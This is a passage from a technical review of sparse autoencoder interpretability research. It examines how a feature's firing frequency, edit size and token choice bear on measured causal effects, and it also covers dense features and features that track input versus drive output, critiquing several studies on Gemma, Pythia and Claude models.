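| KL per token when steered by 10 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

B's effect is now 20 times A's, but which feature has the larger effect depends on the assumed firing strengths. If B usually fired at 50, steering by 10 would be a fifth of its normal edit and would give a KL divergence of 0.02, slightly less than A's. With these effects per firing, B has the larger effect as long as it usually fires at less than about 22 times A's strength (the square root of 500).

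A less obvious assumption is that B's direction has as much effect on ordinary tokens as on the tokens where B fires. B is silent on 99.99% of tokens, so nearly all of the steering happens in places where ablation could not have measured its effect. Guo and colleagues give the general form of this problem. Let $g_i(x) = d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$ be the slope from the attribution formula. In the simplest case, with one token position, ablation lowers the readout on average by about

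$$\mathbb{E}[f_i\,g_i] = \mathbb{E}[f_i]\;\mathbb{E}[g_i] + \operatorname{Cov}(f_i, g_i),$$

while steering by $s$ raises it by about $s\,\mathbb{E}[g_i]$. The covariance is large when the feature tends to fire where the model is sensitive to it. Steering has no such term because its edit is the same everywhere.

For a rare feature, the covariance can account for nearly all of the average effect of ablation. Suppose B's slope is 0.3 on the tokens where it fires and 0.01 elsewhere. Ablation then changes the readout by 0.0003 on average, and 97% of this comes from the covariance. Ablating a single firing changes the readout by 3, but adding 10 units of B to an average token changes it by only 0.1. B might still have a larger effect than A under steering, but by much less than its effect per firing would suggest.

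Features also differ in how much steering they need. Khan and colleagues steered 100 features at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. For 88 features, this coefficient was between 2 and 10. Steering with the other 12 didn't produce that increase at any coefficient up to 20. All 100 had already passed a test of whether they shift the model's output, so even features that pass such a test can have quite different effects at the same coefficient.

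Firing frequency seems to be a poor guide to these differences, at least for side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added one unit of the decoder direction at the last token of 48-token passages, for 300 features in each of four models. The outcomes were how consistently a feature shifted the logits across passages, and how many features in a later layer it disturbed. Duan then tried to predict these outcomes from measurements made before steering. A model given only firing frequency did worse in every case than one given the geometry of the SAE's directions, co-activation and other statistics that exclude activation strength:

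| Model | Gain in rank correlation over frequency alone |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 |

Activation strength alone also beat frequency alone, by 0.14 in GPT-2 small but only 0.01 in Gemma-2-2B. This single-author study provides little evidence about features as rare as B, because it counted frequency on the last tokens of 2,048 passages, where B would be expected to fire 0.2 times. It also measured how cleanly a feature steers, and a feature can steer cleanly while having little effect.

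### Firing and causal features in wider dictionaries

Another way to compare firing with effect is to count the features that fire and the features that affect the output as the dictionary grows. If most features that fire also affect the output, both counts should grow at about the same rate. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with seven Gemma Scope SAEs, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, chosen to have a similar L0. They used 200 prompts of up to 512 tokens from a general corpus.

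They counted a feature as firing if its frequency was above 1 in 10,000. To decide which features were causally active, they used an attribution score,

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\, f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\,\right|\,\right],$$

where $L$ is the KL divergence between the original and the altered output. The cut-off was the score that 2% of features exceeded in the smallest SAE, and they kept this value for the others.

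| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64 times |
| Firing features | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
| Causally active features | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

Sarkar and Deka suggest that a layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output. In their view, as the dictionary gets wider, it soon covers most of them, and the remaining features describe activity that hardly affects the output. They estimate the limit at about 1,990 (confidence interval 545 to 5,130) from a curve fitted to the four widest SAEs.

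The result is suggestive, but the growth was very uneven. The causal count fell from 328 to 240 and then 171 as the dictionary widened to 65,536 features, and then mostly rose. Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to feature splitting, in which two narrower features share an effect that was large enough to be counted when it belonged to one feature. They had not kept the decoder directions needed to test this properly. The explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the main result, because splitting could lower the scores of many features without any change in what the model uses.

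Suppose one feature scores ten times the cut-off, and a wider dictionary splits it into equal pieces that fire on different tokens but have the same effect as the original when they fire. With four pieces, each scores 2.5 times the cut-off, so the causal count rises from one to four. With 16 pieces, each scores about 0.6 times the cut-off, so the count falls from one to zero. The count changes even though the same tokens depend on the same direction in all three cases.

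### What the attribution score measures

The score includes the feature's activation, so its average contains the frequency factor from the arithmetic above. With L0 fixed, widening the dictionary 64-fold lowers the average firing frequency 64-fold. The typical score also falls unless the effect per firing rises to compensate. We should therefore expect dilution alone to make the causal count grow more slowly than the dictionary, whether or not the layer has more important directions left to find.

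Three of Sarkar and Deka's own controls suggest that the score depends heavily on firing:

- When they replaced the trained encoder with a random one, nearly every feature fired, and the causal count rose from 328 to 3,040. The model and the decoder directions were unchanged.
- When they kept the encoder and replaced the decoder with random directions, the count fell only to 225. About two-thirds of it therefore survived the loss of the directions that an intervention would actually use.
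- When they used SAEs whose L0 was free to vary with width, the count rose from 328 to 28,801, or 88-fold, which is faster than the dictionary grew.

Sarkar and Deka regard the last result as a confound that matching L0 removes. Matching removes the drift in L0, but the score still depends on firing. They acknowledge that the count identifies features with a consequential activation pattern but does not recover the causal directions. In a synthetic test, their SAEs recovered none of the 50 known causal directions.

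The cut-off adds a further problem, since 2% of any 16,384-feature dictionary is 328 features. Gemma-2-9B also gave 328, and the paper notes that its calibration guarantees this. For the same reason, the finding that about 98% of firing features in the smallest SAE are causally inert is mostly a consequence of where the line was drawn. The growth from 328 to 1,427 doesn't follow automatically, but it does depend on the line:

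| Cut-off, relative to the original | Growth in causal count over the 64-fold widening |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.42 times |
| 0.3 | 12.26 times |
| 1 | 4.35 times |
| 3 | 3.10 times |
| 10 | 4.43 times |

At the loosest cut-off, the causal count grew faster than the count of firing features. Before running the check, Sarkar and Deka had set a criterion that growth stay below tenfold for at least four of the five cut-offs. Only three cut-offs met it. Sarkar and Deka report this failure and attribute it to noise among low scores. An appendix reports growth of 4.0–4.7 times for cut-offs from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 12.26 times at the 0.3 cut-off.

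The amount of text may also limit the causal count, because the calculation uses only the last token of each prompt. If this applies to the activations as well as the output, all the scores come from 200 tokens. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would then have a 98% chance of never firing in the sample and scoring zero. The total number of firings would also be the same at every width, even though the largest width has 64 times as many features as the smallest.

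The score is a weak proxy for ablation. Across 1,000 features, its rank correlation was 0.84 with exact activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another run, but only 0.36 with zero-ablation and 0.19 with mean-ablation. The mean-ablation correlation was not distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the formula takes its gradient from a reference run, where the model's sensitivity may differ from its sensitivity on the original text. It uses a reference run because the gradient of KL divergence is zero at the unedited activations.

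Sarkar and Deka also compared firing frequency with causal membership directly, in 20 SAEs from four families. The rank correlation was 0.24 overall, below their target of 0.70. It was 0.74 for TopK SAEs and between −0.70 and −0.10 for standard SAEs and two variants of them, gated and p-annealed. They conclude that outside the TopK family, rare features are more likely than common ones to be causal. They argue that keeping only the largest activations, as TopK SAEs do, links how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires, and that the score is sensitive to strength.

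This would be a striking result if it held for individual features, because the frequency factor in the score favors the opposite correlation. But the correlations seem too large for that. When 2% of features count as causal, a rank correlation between frequency and causal membership can't exceed about 0.24 in magnitude unless nearly all the features have the same frequency. Correlations of 0.74 and −0.70 would make sense if each data point were a whole SAE, with about five SAEs per family. They would then measure whether SAEs that fire more densely have more causal features, and five points are too few to determine even the sign of that relationship.

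### Frequent features get larger edits

Ablating features instead of estimating their effects avoids most of these problems, but zero-ablation makes a larger edit when a feature fires more strongly, because it removes the whole activation. In the single-author preprint *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated single features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, usually at the tokens where they fired most strongly, and recorded the KL divergence. The median edit size was 3.60 for the tenth of features that fire least often and 14.76 for the tenth that fire most often.

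If KL divergence grows with the square of the edit size, this 4.1-fold difference would make the raw effects of the most frequent features about 17 times larger, even if the model were equally sensitive to all features. Evidence from a different model also suggests that edit size is a major factor. In the Pythia-410M ablations from *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, activation strength alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence.

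Some of the difference in edit size may come from the choice of tokens. A feature that fires 10,000 times has more chances to produce an extreme activation than one that fires ten times, so its strongest activation will tend to be larger even if both features have the same typical strength.

Correcting for edit size can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained dictionary with features of similar frequency in an untrained, random one. The median ratio of effects across all possible pairs of a trained and a random feature summarizes the comparison.

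| Measure of effect | Trained relative to random | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence ÷ edit size | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

Rare trained features have about a third less effect than random ones on the first measure but about two-thirds more on the second, even though the features and ablations were the same. After correcting for edit size, firing frequency no longer predicted the effect in either dictionary, and Noël concludes that edit size explains the apparent influence of frequency.

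This is the most direct evidence here on whether frequent features matter more when they fire, but it comes from only 40 trained features and 35 random ones. The correction may also be incomplete. If KL divergence grows with the square of the edit size, dividing by edit size once leaves the result proportional to edit size. The most frequent features should then still score about four times as high as the rarest. If they don't, the model must be less sensitive to their directions than to the rare features' directions. Dividing by the square of the edit size would test this.

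Corrections of this kind also seem uncommon. Noël examined five published papers that ablate single features, including those by Marks and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. Four don't mention dividing the effect by edit size, and the fifth uses a different measure. The four studies may have included this correction without reporting it, but a reader can't tell whether a feature with a large reported effect has an influential direction or simply a large activation.

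### The same feature at different tokens

The mean effect per firing is also hard to estimate because the effect varies widely between tokens. Researchers often ablate a feature only where it fires most strongly. The hypothetical sailing feature has an activation of 22 at its strongest firing and 4 at a typical one. If KL divergence grows with the square of the activation, the effect measured at the strongest firing would be about 30 times the effect at a typical one. Multiplying that measurement by the firing frequency would overstate the average effect over the corpus.

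A feature's strongest token also depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs per model from the same starting values, changing one training choice in each, so feature 500, for example, began as the same direction in all six. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature had the same strongest token in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Choosing at random from the tokens where the feature fired would have given 3.5%. Agreement was higher among Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, but no pair had the same strongest token for more than 48% of its matched features.

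Measuring SAEs at different tokens can make them appear to differ in how much a feature matters. When Noël measured each of six SAEs at its own strongest tokens, differences between SAEs in the effects of particular features seemed to account for 7.6% of the variance in effects in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. Measuring all six at the same tokens reduced these shares to 0.0% and 2.4%. Another reasonable rule for choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, so part of the reduction in that model depends on the rule.

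In an earlier analysis, differences between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and differences between features accounted for 16.9%. Noël has since replaced that analysis with a better-controlled one, so the exact share is uncertain. Position in the text, activation strength and the rank of the firing together explained 0.5% of the token-to-token variation. This does not necessarily contradict the importance of edit size, because the analysis used each feature's six strongest firings, which probably have similar activations, while comparisons between features cover a much wider range.

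A few features also account for much of the total effect. In samples of 300 features from nine Gemma Scope SAEs, the top 5% (15 features) accounted for 36% to 73% of it. A plot of average effect against frequency could therefore change noticeably depending on whether the sample included a handful of these features. Medians are less sensitive to this, but they provide little information about the few features with the most influence.

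### How often the top token changes

Across Noël's layer-12 dictionaries, ablating a feature changed the most probable token in 1.7% to 11% of cases, so most of these ablations would not have changed the model's next word under greedy decoding. In 46% of measurements, ablation raised the probability of the token that was already most probable.

Frequency affects this measure too. If ablating B changed the top token in 11% of its firings, it would cause about 11 changes in a million tokens. Ablating A would cause 3,400, even at a rate of only 1.7%. These totals matter to someone who wants to know how much of a model's ordinary output depends on a feature, but for changing one particular answer, only the effect at that token matters.

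The low rates also make top-token changes a noisy way to compare features. At a rate of 1.7%, 100 ablations would produce fewer than two changes on average, and about 18% of such samples would contain none. KL divergence can distinguish between features using far fewer ablations.

Noël's results need replication. Both models belong to the Gemma family, and the six-SAE experiments used dictionaries trained on 12 million tokens, whereas Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on billions. The evidence that shared tokens remove the disagreement depends on these dictionaries, though the finding that SAEs choose different tokens also holds for Gemma Scope. An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance isn't a property of a feature, but Noël withdrew this after controlling for token position. Noël withdrew five claims in total during the project, and effects that looked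 significant on 96 sequences of text repeatedly disappeared on 384. Noël recommends treating any effect found on a single corpus as provisional, including those in the paper.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies support the idea that a feature can fire regularly without much effect on the output, and that frequency alone is a poor way to find influential features. They also indirectly agree on why frequent features can look influential. Sarkar and Deka attribute the positive correlation between frequency and effect in TopK SAEs to a link between frequency and activation strength. Noël measured such a link and found that frequency stopped predicting the effect once edit size was taken into account.

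Sarkar and Deka report that rare features are more likely to be causal in three of their four SAE families, while Noël finds no relationship between frequency and causal effect after dividing by edit size. The conflict is sharper because Sarkar and Deka's score includes both frequency and activation strength, which rise together in Noël's data, so the score should have favored frequent features on both counts. For rare features to score higher anyway, the model would have to be much more sensitive to their directions. Noël's comparison could have missed some of that sensitivity if dividing by edit size undercorrects, but it seems more likely that Sarkar and Deka's negative correlations describe whole SAEs or reflect weaknesses in their score.

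Of the two tests, Noël's more directly addresses whether frequent features have more effect per firing, because it ablates the features and separates edit size from frequency. Its result comes from a small sample and applies to ablation at strong firings. To estimate the effect of typical firings, a study would have to ablate each feature at a random sample of the tokens where it fires, and report its frequency, edit size and effect per firing separately. The effect of steering a feature on tokens where it does not normally fire would need a separate measurement.

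## Features that fire on almost every token

Features that fire on a large share of all tokens, called dense features, are the first to examine when testing whether frequent firing is a sign of influence. Cut-offs differ, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses 10% of tokens. The paper's counts imply that about 105 of the 16,384 Gemma Scope features at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B are dense. These are 0.6% of the dictionary, but on average at least ten of them fire on each token.

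The number of dense features depends on how an SAE enforces sparsity. In an informal update of June 2024, Anthropic compared standard SAEs with TopK and gated ones. (A gated SAE decides separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.)

| SAE | L0 | Features firing on over 1% of tokens | Features firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
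| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

With $k$ at 20, the TopK SAE had four times as many features that fired on more than 1% of tokens as the standard SAE, although about half as many features fired on each token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) reports that, for Gemma-2-9B, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more features that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These features made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in all three designs.

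In 2025 research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why the newer designs allow dense features. A penalty on L0 depends only on the average firing frequency. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to this penalty as 500 features that fire on 0.1% each, and it will survive training if it reduces the reconstruction error enough. The standard loss also penalizes activation strength, so a feature with an activation of 10 on half of all tokens adds $5\lambda$ to that loss, which probably helps to keep such features out.

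Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) acknowledges that researchers there had often assumed dense features were noise or background activity. This was reasonable because, in the 2024 comparison, a TopK SAE with $k$ at 100 had dozens of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. Lower values of $k$ gave better results, so the problem looked like a product of the training settings. But the usual labeling method can also miss what a feature does. For example, a feature that tracks position within a sentence could fire on passages about any topic.

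### Weighting interpretability by frequency

A dictionary's interpretability score is usually the plain average of its features' label scores. Smith and colleagues object that this hides dense features, because each one counts no more than a feature that hardly ever fires. They recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing frequency. With $p_i$ for a feature's firing frequency and $s_i$ for its label score, this is

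$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose 9,990 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and have labels that score 0.8, while ten features each fire on 50% of tokens and have labels that score 0.1. The unweighted average label score is 0.80. But about 15 features fire on a typical token, and five of them come from the group of ten, so the average weighted by firing frequency is only 0.57. The weighted average is more realistic for someone trying to read the features active on a prompt.

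Adjusting average interpretability scores for how often features fire can change which SAE scores higher. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained SAEs whose activations could only be 0 or 1. These seemed more interpretable than ordinary SAEs, but they also had more uninterpretable features that fired extremely often. When the scores were adjusted for frequency, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher.

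Weighting features by frequency still accounts only for how often they fire. A readable feature that fires constantly but never affects the output raises the weighted average as much as an equally frequent one that determines many answers. Weighting by average causal effect would fix this, but it would require ablating every feature.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. At every sparsity level, label scores tended to fall as firing frequency rose. They added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's firing frequency. The penalty eliminated nearly all the high-frequency features but slightly increased reconstruction error, and it usually improved the weighted score relative to standard JumpReLU SAEs.

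They were unsure whether this was an improvement. The penalty might just split a dense feature into several equally unreadable ones that each fire less often, or it might remove directions that are meaningful in the model. They had not tested the new SAEs on steering. Google DeepMind nevertheless used a similar penalty in its next public collection, for the Gemma 3 models (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming. These SAEs will therefore have few dense features even if the models contain signals that vary on every token.

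### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the training procedure or from the model's activity. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, then set the residual stream's activity to zero in the subspace spanned by the dense features. A new SAE trained on the remaining activity developed almost no dense features, although it should have if the training procedure alone produced them. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

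This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that the model uses it. The control matched the number of features removed, but probably not the amount of variance removed. An SAE might learn dense features for whichever directions vary most, whether or not later layers depend on them.

Dense features also tend to come in opposed pairs. For each pair of features, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, then scored each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, because another feature had nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

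The SAE probably imposes this pairing. Its activations can't be negative, so a quantity that can take either sign needs one feature for positive values and another for negative ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an idealized SAE needs at most two features for data that vary along a single line. With a small sparsity penalty, the SAE uses one feature if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposed pair otherwise. Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. The theory is compatible with the training test because the model can supply a dense signal that the SAE then splits in two.

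Pairing makes firing frequency harder to interpret. If each feature in a pair fires on 45% of tokens, the model's activity varies along their shared line on about 90% of tokens. Ablating one feature removes only half of that signal. If their directions are exactly opposite, steering one feature up by 3 is the same edit as steering the other down by 3.

### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features from Gemma Scope into six kinds, but tested only two of them by intervention:

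| Kind | How they identified it | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Activity along the direction changes with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | None |
| Context-binding | Fires on long runs of tokens about one topic, which differs from text to text | Steering |
| Nullspace | Encoder direction lies partly where the unembedding matrix has least effect | Ablation |
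| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | None |
| Meaningful-word | Firing is predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | None |
| Principal-component | Decoder direction is close to the direction of greatest variance | None |

Context-binding features are perhaps the most surprising. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B at least 400 tokens of text to continue. During generation, they removed the pair's subspace and added one feature's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in that text. A judge model then compared the continuation with the earlier passages associated with each feature and chose the closer match.

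For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict went in the intended direction, compared with about half expected if steering had no effect. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge called only 2–5% of cases unclear when it saw passages from the same text, but 53–80% when the passages came from other texts. This suggests that these features mark a topic within the current text but have no fixed topic across texts. The paper acknowledges that the features could still represent some general property that no one has named.

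Nullspace features make up about 40% of dense features at layer 25. They barely affect any particular word directly, but some of them affect the model's confidence. Sun and colleagues fixed the activity along each nullspace feature's direction at the SAE's decoder bias, then measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. For some directions, entropy changed much more than for 50 randomly chosen features.

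Ablating the pair with the largest effect made the model more certain. Freezing the final rescaling of the residual stream reduced this effect, so the model apparently uses this direction to lengthen the vector. The rescaling then shrinks the rest of the vector, and the resulting smaller logits spread the probability more evenly. Other nullspace features had a negligible effect on entropy.

The interpretations of the position, alphabet, meaningful-word and principal-component groups rest on correlations or on the geometry of the directions. They may well be right, but this evidence doesn't establish that the model uses these features. Sun and colleagues also explained less than half of the dense features they found. Anthropic offered plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million that reconstructs the outputs of a Claude model's internal layers.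 Many of these concerned tokenization or grammar. The dense features in this dictionary did not form opposed pairs, which is further reason to attribute the pairing to the SAE.

### A nearly constant feature as a fixed offset

Some features fire on nearly every token of a text at about the same strength. With $r$ for a feature's average activation, one can split its contribution to the reconstruction into two parts:

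$$f_i(x)\,d_i = r\,d_i + (f_i(x) - r)\,d_i$$

A feature's contribution to the reconstruction on each token is the sum of its mean contribution and a deviation from that mean. The mean is a fixed offset that could be moved into the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ without changing any reconstruction. Only the deviation distinguishes one token from another. Zero-ablation removes both the mean and the deviation, while mean-ablation removes only the deviation.

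Suppose a feature has an average activation of 10 and typically varies by 0.5, and its decoder direction has length 1. Zero-ablation makes an edit of size 10, but mean-ablation makes one of only about 0.5. In general, the mean squared edit size under zero-ablation exceeds that under mean-ablation by $r^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_i^2] = r^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f_i)$$

| Feature | Mean squared edit, zero-ablation | Mean squared edit, mean-ablation | Ratio |
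|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 0.03% of tokens, always at 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 | 1.0 |
| Fires on 40% of tokens, always at 10 | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
| Stays near 10, typically varying by 0.5 | 100.25 | 0.25 | 401 |

If KL divergence grows with the square of the edit size, zero-ablating the last feature would have about 400 times the effect of mean-ablating it, though an edit of 10 may be too large for this approximation. A researcher who zero-ablates the feature could measure a KL divergence of 0.4 and call it important, while one who mean-ablates it could measure 0.001 and call it irrelevant.

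Both would be correct about their own edit. The later layers were trained with the offset always present, so removing it can disrupt them even if the small changes from token to token have no effect on them. Mean-ablation is the better test of whether the feature gives the model any information about the current token.

A well-trained SAE should have few features that fire on almost every token of its training text. Dorrell shows that the best decoder bias is close to a median of the data, which absorbs most of any constant component. Consistent with this, dense features usually fire on 10–50% of tokens. However, Sun and colleagues found a group of dense features in Gemma Scope whose decoder directions align with the decoder bias. These features would partly act by increasing or decreasing the offset that the bias adds.

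A sparse feature can also be nearly constant on a narrow set of prompts. For example, a feature for Danish might stay near 10 throughout a Danish newspaper. If the mean used for ablation came from English web pages, where the feature is about zero, mean-ablation would remove this constant offset and give about the same result as zero-ablation.

Steering has a similar problem with scale. If the nearly constant feature has a maximum of 11, clamping it to five times that value moves the residual stream by about 45, which is 90 times the feature's typical variation. Any resulting change in the text may therefore be weak evidence of how the model normally uses the direction.

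### Dense features that do not steer

If raising a dense feature's activation produces no recognizable topic in the text, its opposite feature may still be firing and partly canceling the edit. The first step is therefore to remove both features' contributions before steering, as Sun and colleagues did. If there is still no topic, the feature may carry little information, have a function that doesn't show up as a topic, or be an artifact of the SAE.

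Mean-ablating a feature that carries little information should have almost no effect on varied text, even if zero-ablating it has a large one. It is better to ablate the whole pair and to look at the largest effects as well as the average, because a small variation might matter on only a few tokens and barely change the average.

If a feature tracks position or regulates confidence, mean-ablating it should change the model's predictions without favoring any one topic. Detecting what the feature does requires a measure suited to its function, such as entropy for confidence. Steering a sentence-position feature could show whether it makes the model end sentences earlier or later. Evaluating a context-binding feature requires information about what it fired on earlier in the same text. A benchmark such as *AxBench*, which tests for one fixed concept, would probably count context-binding features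 as failures.

An artifact is harder to identify because a feature can be arbitrary even when its subspace is not. Anthropic cites earlier work in which dense features from different training runs spanned consistent subspaces but often pointed in different directions. One could compare steering along the feature's direction with equally large edits along random directions in the same subspace. If the effects were similar, the subspace might influence the model, but there would be little reason to study that feature.

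Sun and colleagues suggest that some dense features may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. In that case, a frequency penalty or a wider dictionary should yield several interpretable features with distinct effects when ablated. Features that fire less often but are just as hard to interpret would not be an improvement.

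## Features that track the input and features that drive the output

A sparse feature can change a model's output in ways that aren't apparent from the text it fires on. One cause is that its encoder direction determines when it fires, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream. The feature fires in response to text the model has already read, but it affects which token the model might write next. The training loss doesn't require a feature to affect the same word it fires on.

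A feature might fire on the last word of "the crew hoisted the" and promote "sail". Someone who looked only at the tokens it fires on would see "the" many times and might mistake the feature for one about grammar. Another feature might fire on the word "sail" and indicate that this word is in the input. Steering with that feature may not make the model write "sail", because the word after "sail" is usually a different one. The two roles would still differ if a single vector served both, since a direction for "the next word is sail" is useful before the word appears in the text.

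### Early evidence from steering and labels

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether the text that activates a feature predicts the effect of steering with it. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views, using factors from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell sharply outside the range from −5 to 5, so the researchers compared other effects within that range.

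Some effects matched the labels. Moving a feature labeled as an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, even though the feature doesn't appear to fire on texts about immigration. A feature about immigration itself increased them by 3.9%. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts in which it fires.

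That conclusion is reasonable, but these side effects are weak evidence that a feature's two directions concern different things. People who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, so a model pushed toward one view might express the other even if the feature's label is exactly right. In a few preliminary experiments, instructions in the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which supports this explanation. The study also estimated probabilities from ten samples per question, so small differences may be noise.

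*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature at layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text it fires on has no simple description, because it fires where such a word is likely to come next, and many different sentences can lead up to one. The paper calls this an output feature, meaning one whose effect on the output is easy to explain in words.

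To look for more of them, they scored labels by intervention. A language model wrote a label $z$ for each feature after seeing which next tokens became more probable when the feature was steered. A scorer model then read text generated with steering, $i$, and text generated without it, $g$. The intervention score is the average increase in the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the label:

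$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(z \mid i) - \ln p(z \mid g)\big]$$

If the scorer assigns the label a probability of 0.002 after ordinary text and 0.006 after steered text, that pair contributes $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A strong enough edit can make almost any effect easy to name by forcing the same few words every time, so Paulo and colleagues adjusted the edit strength for each feature until the KL divergence was about the same for all features.

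They then compared these scores with how well a second set of labels predicted firing. These labels were written from the texts on which the features fire. At layer 32 the correlation was slightly negative, so features whose firing was hard to describe had effects that were, if anything, a little easier to describe. There was little correlation at layer 41 or in early layers, where all intervention scores were low. The evidence that output features exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general trade-off between the two kinds of label.

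### Labels based on what a feature promotes

The two kinds of label can also complement each other. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Steering with it promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone.

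They compared three sources of labels: the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, the tokens that score highest and lowest when the decoder direction is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is clamped to a high value. Each label then had to pass two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that should activate it.
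- **Output test.** A judge model reads the label and three sets of generated text. One set comes from steering with the feature, and the other two come from steering with random features. The label passes if the judge picks the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

Labels for residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B passed the output test 49.2% of the time when they were based on firing, 56.5% when based on the unembedding projection, and 54.9% when based on measured logit changes. Labels based on firing did better on the input test, and combining the sources gave the best results on both tests.

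The gap of about seven percentage points is fairly modest. Labels based on firing still did 16 points better than guessing, so what a feature fires on often gives some indication of what it promotes. Even the best single source failed on more than 40% of features, either because the labels were poor or because many features have no effect that a short label can describe. The projection has the advantage of needing no text, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used it to find inputs that activate features previously thought never to fire.

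### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues turned the distinction into two numbers for each feature. Both start from the unembedding projection. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens to which the decoder direction gives the highest scores. For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and found the token with the highest activation in each. With $T$ for those tokens,

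$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature that fires most strongly on a token from $\ell$ in 37 of 45 sentences scores 0.82. The score is high when the feature fires on the tokens its decoder direction promotes. A low score is harder to interpret, because the feature may fire on different tokens from those it promotes, or the projection may be uninformative.

The output score tests whether steering actually promotes the tokens in $\ell$. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and the experimenter increases the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. Let $p$ be the probability of the token in $\ell$ that now ranks highest, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in a rank-weighted probability:

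$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Increasing every feature by the same amount largely avoids the problem that ablation makes larger edits to frequent features. As written, though, the method doesn't add back the SAE's error term, so the score also includes the effect of removing that term.

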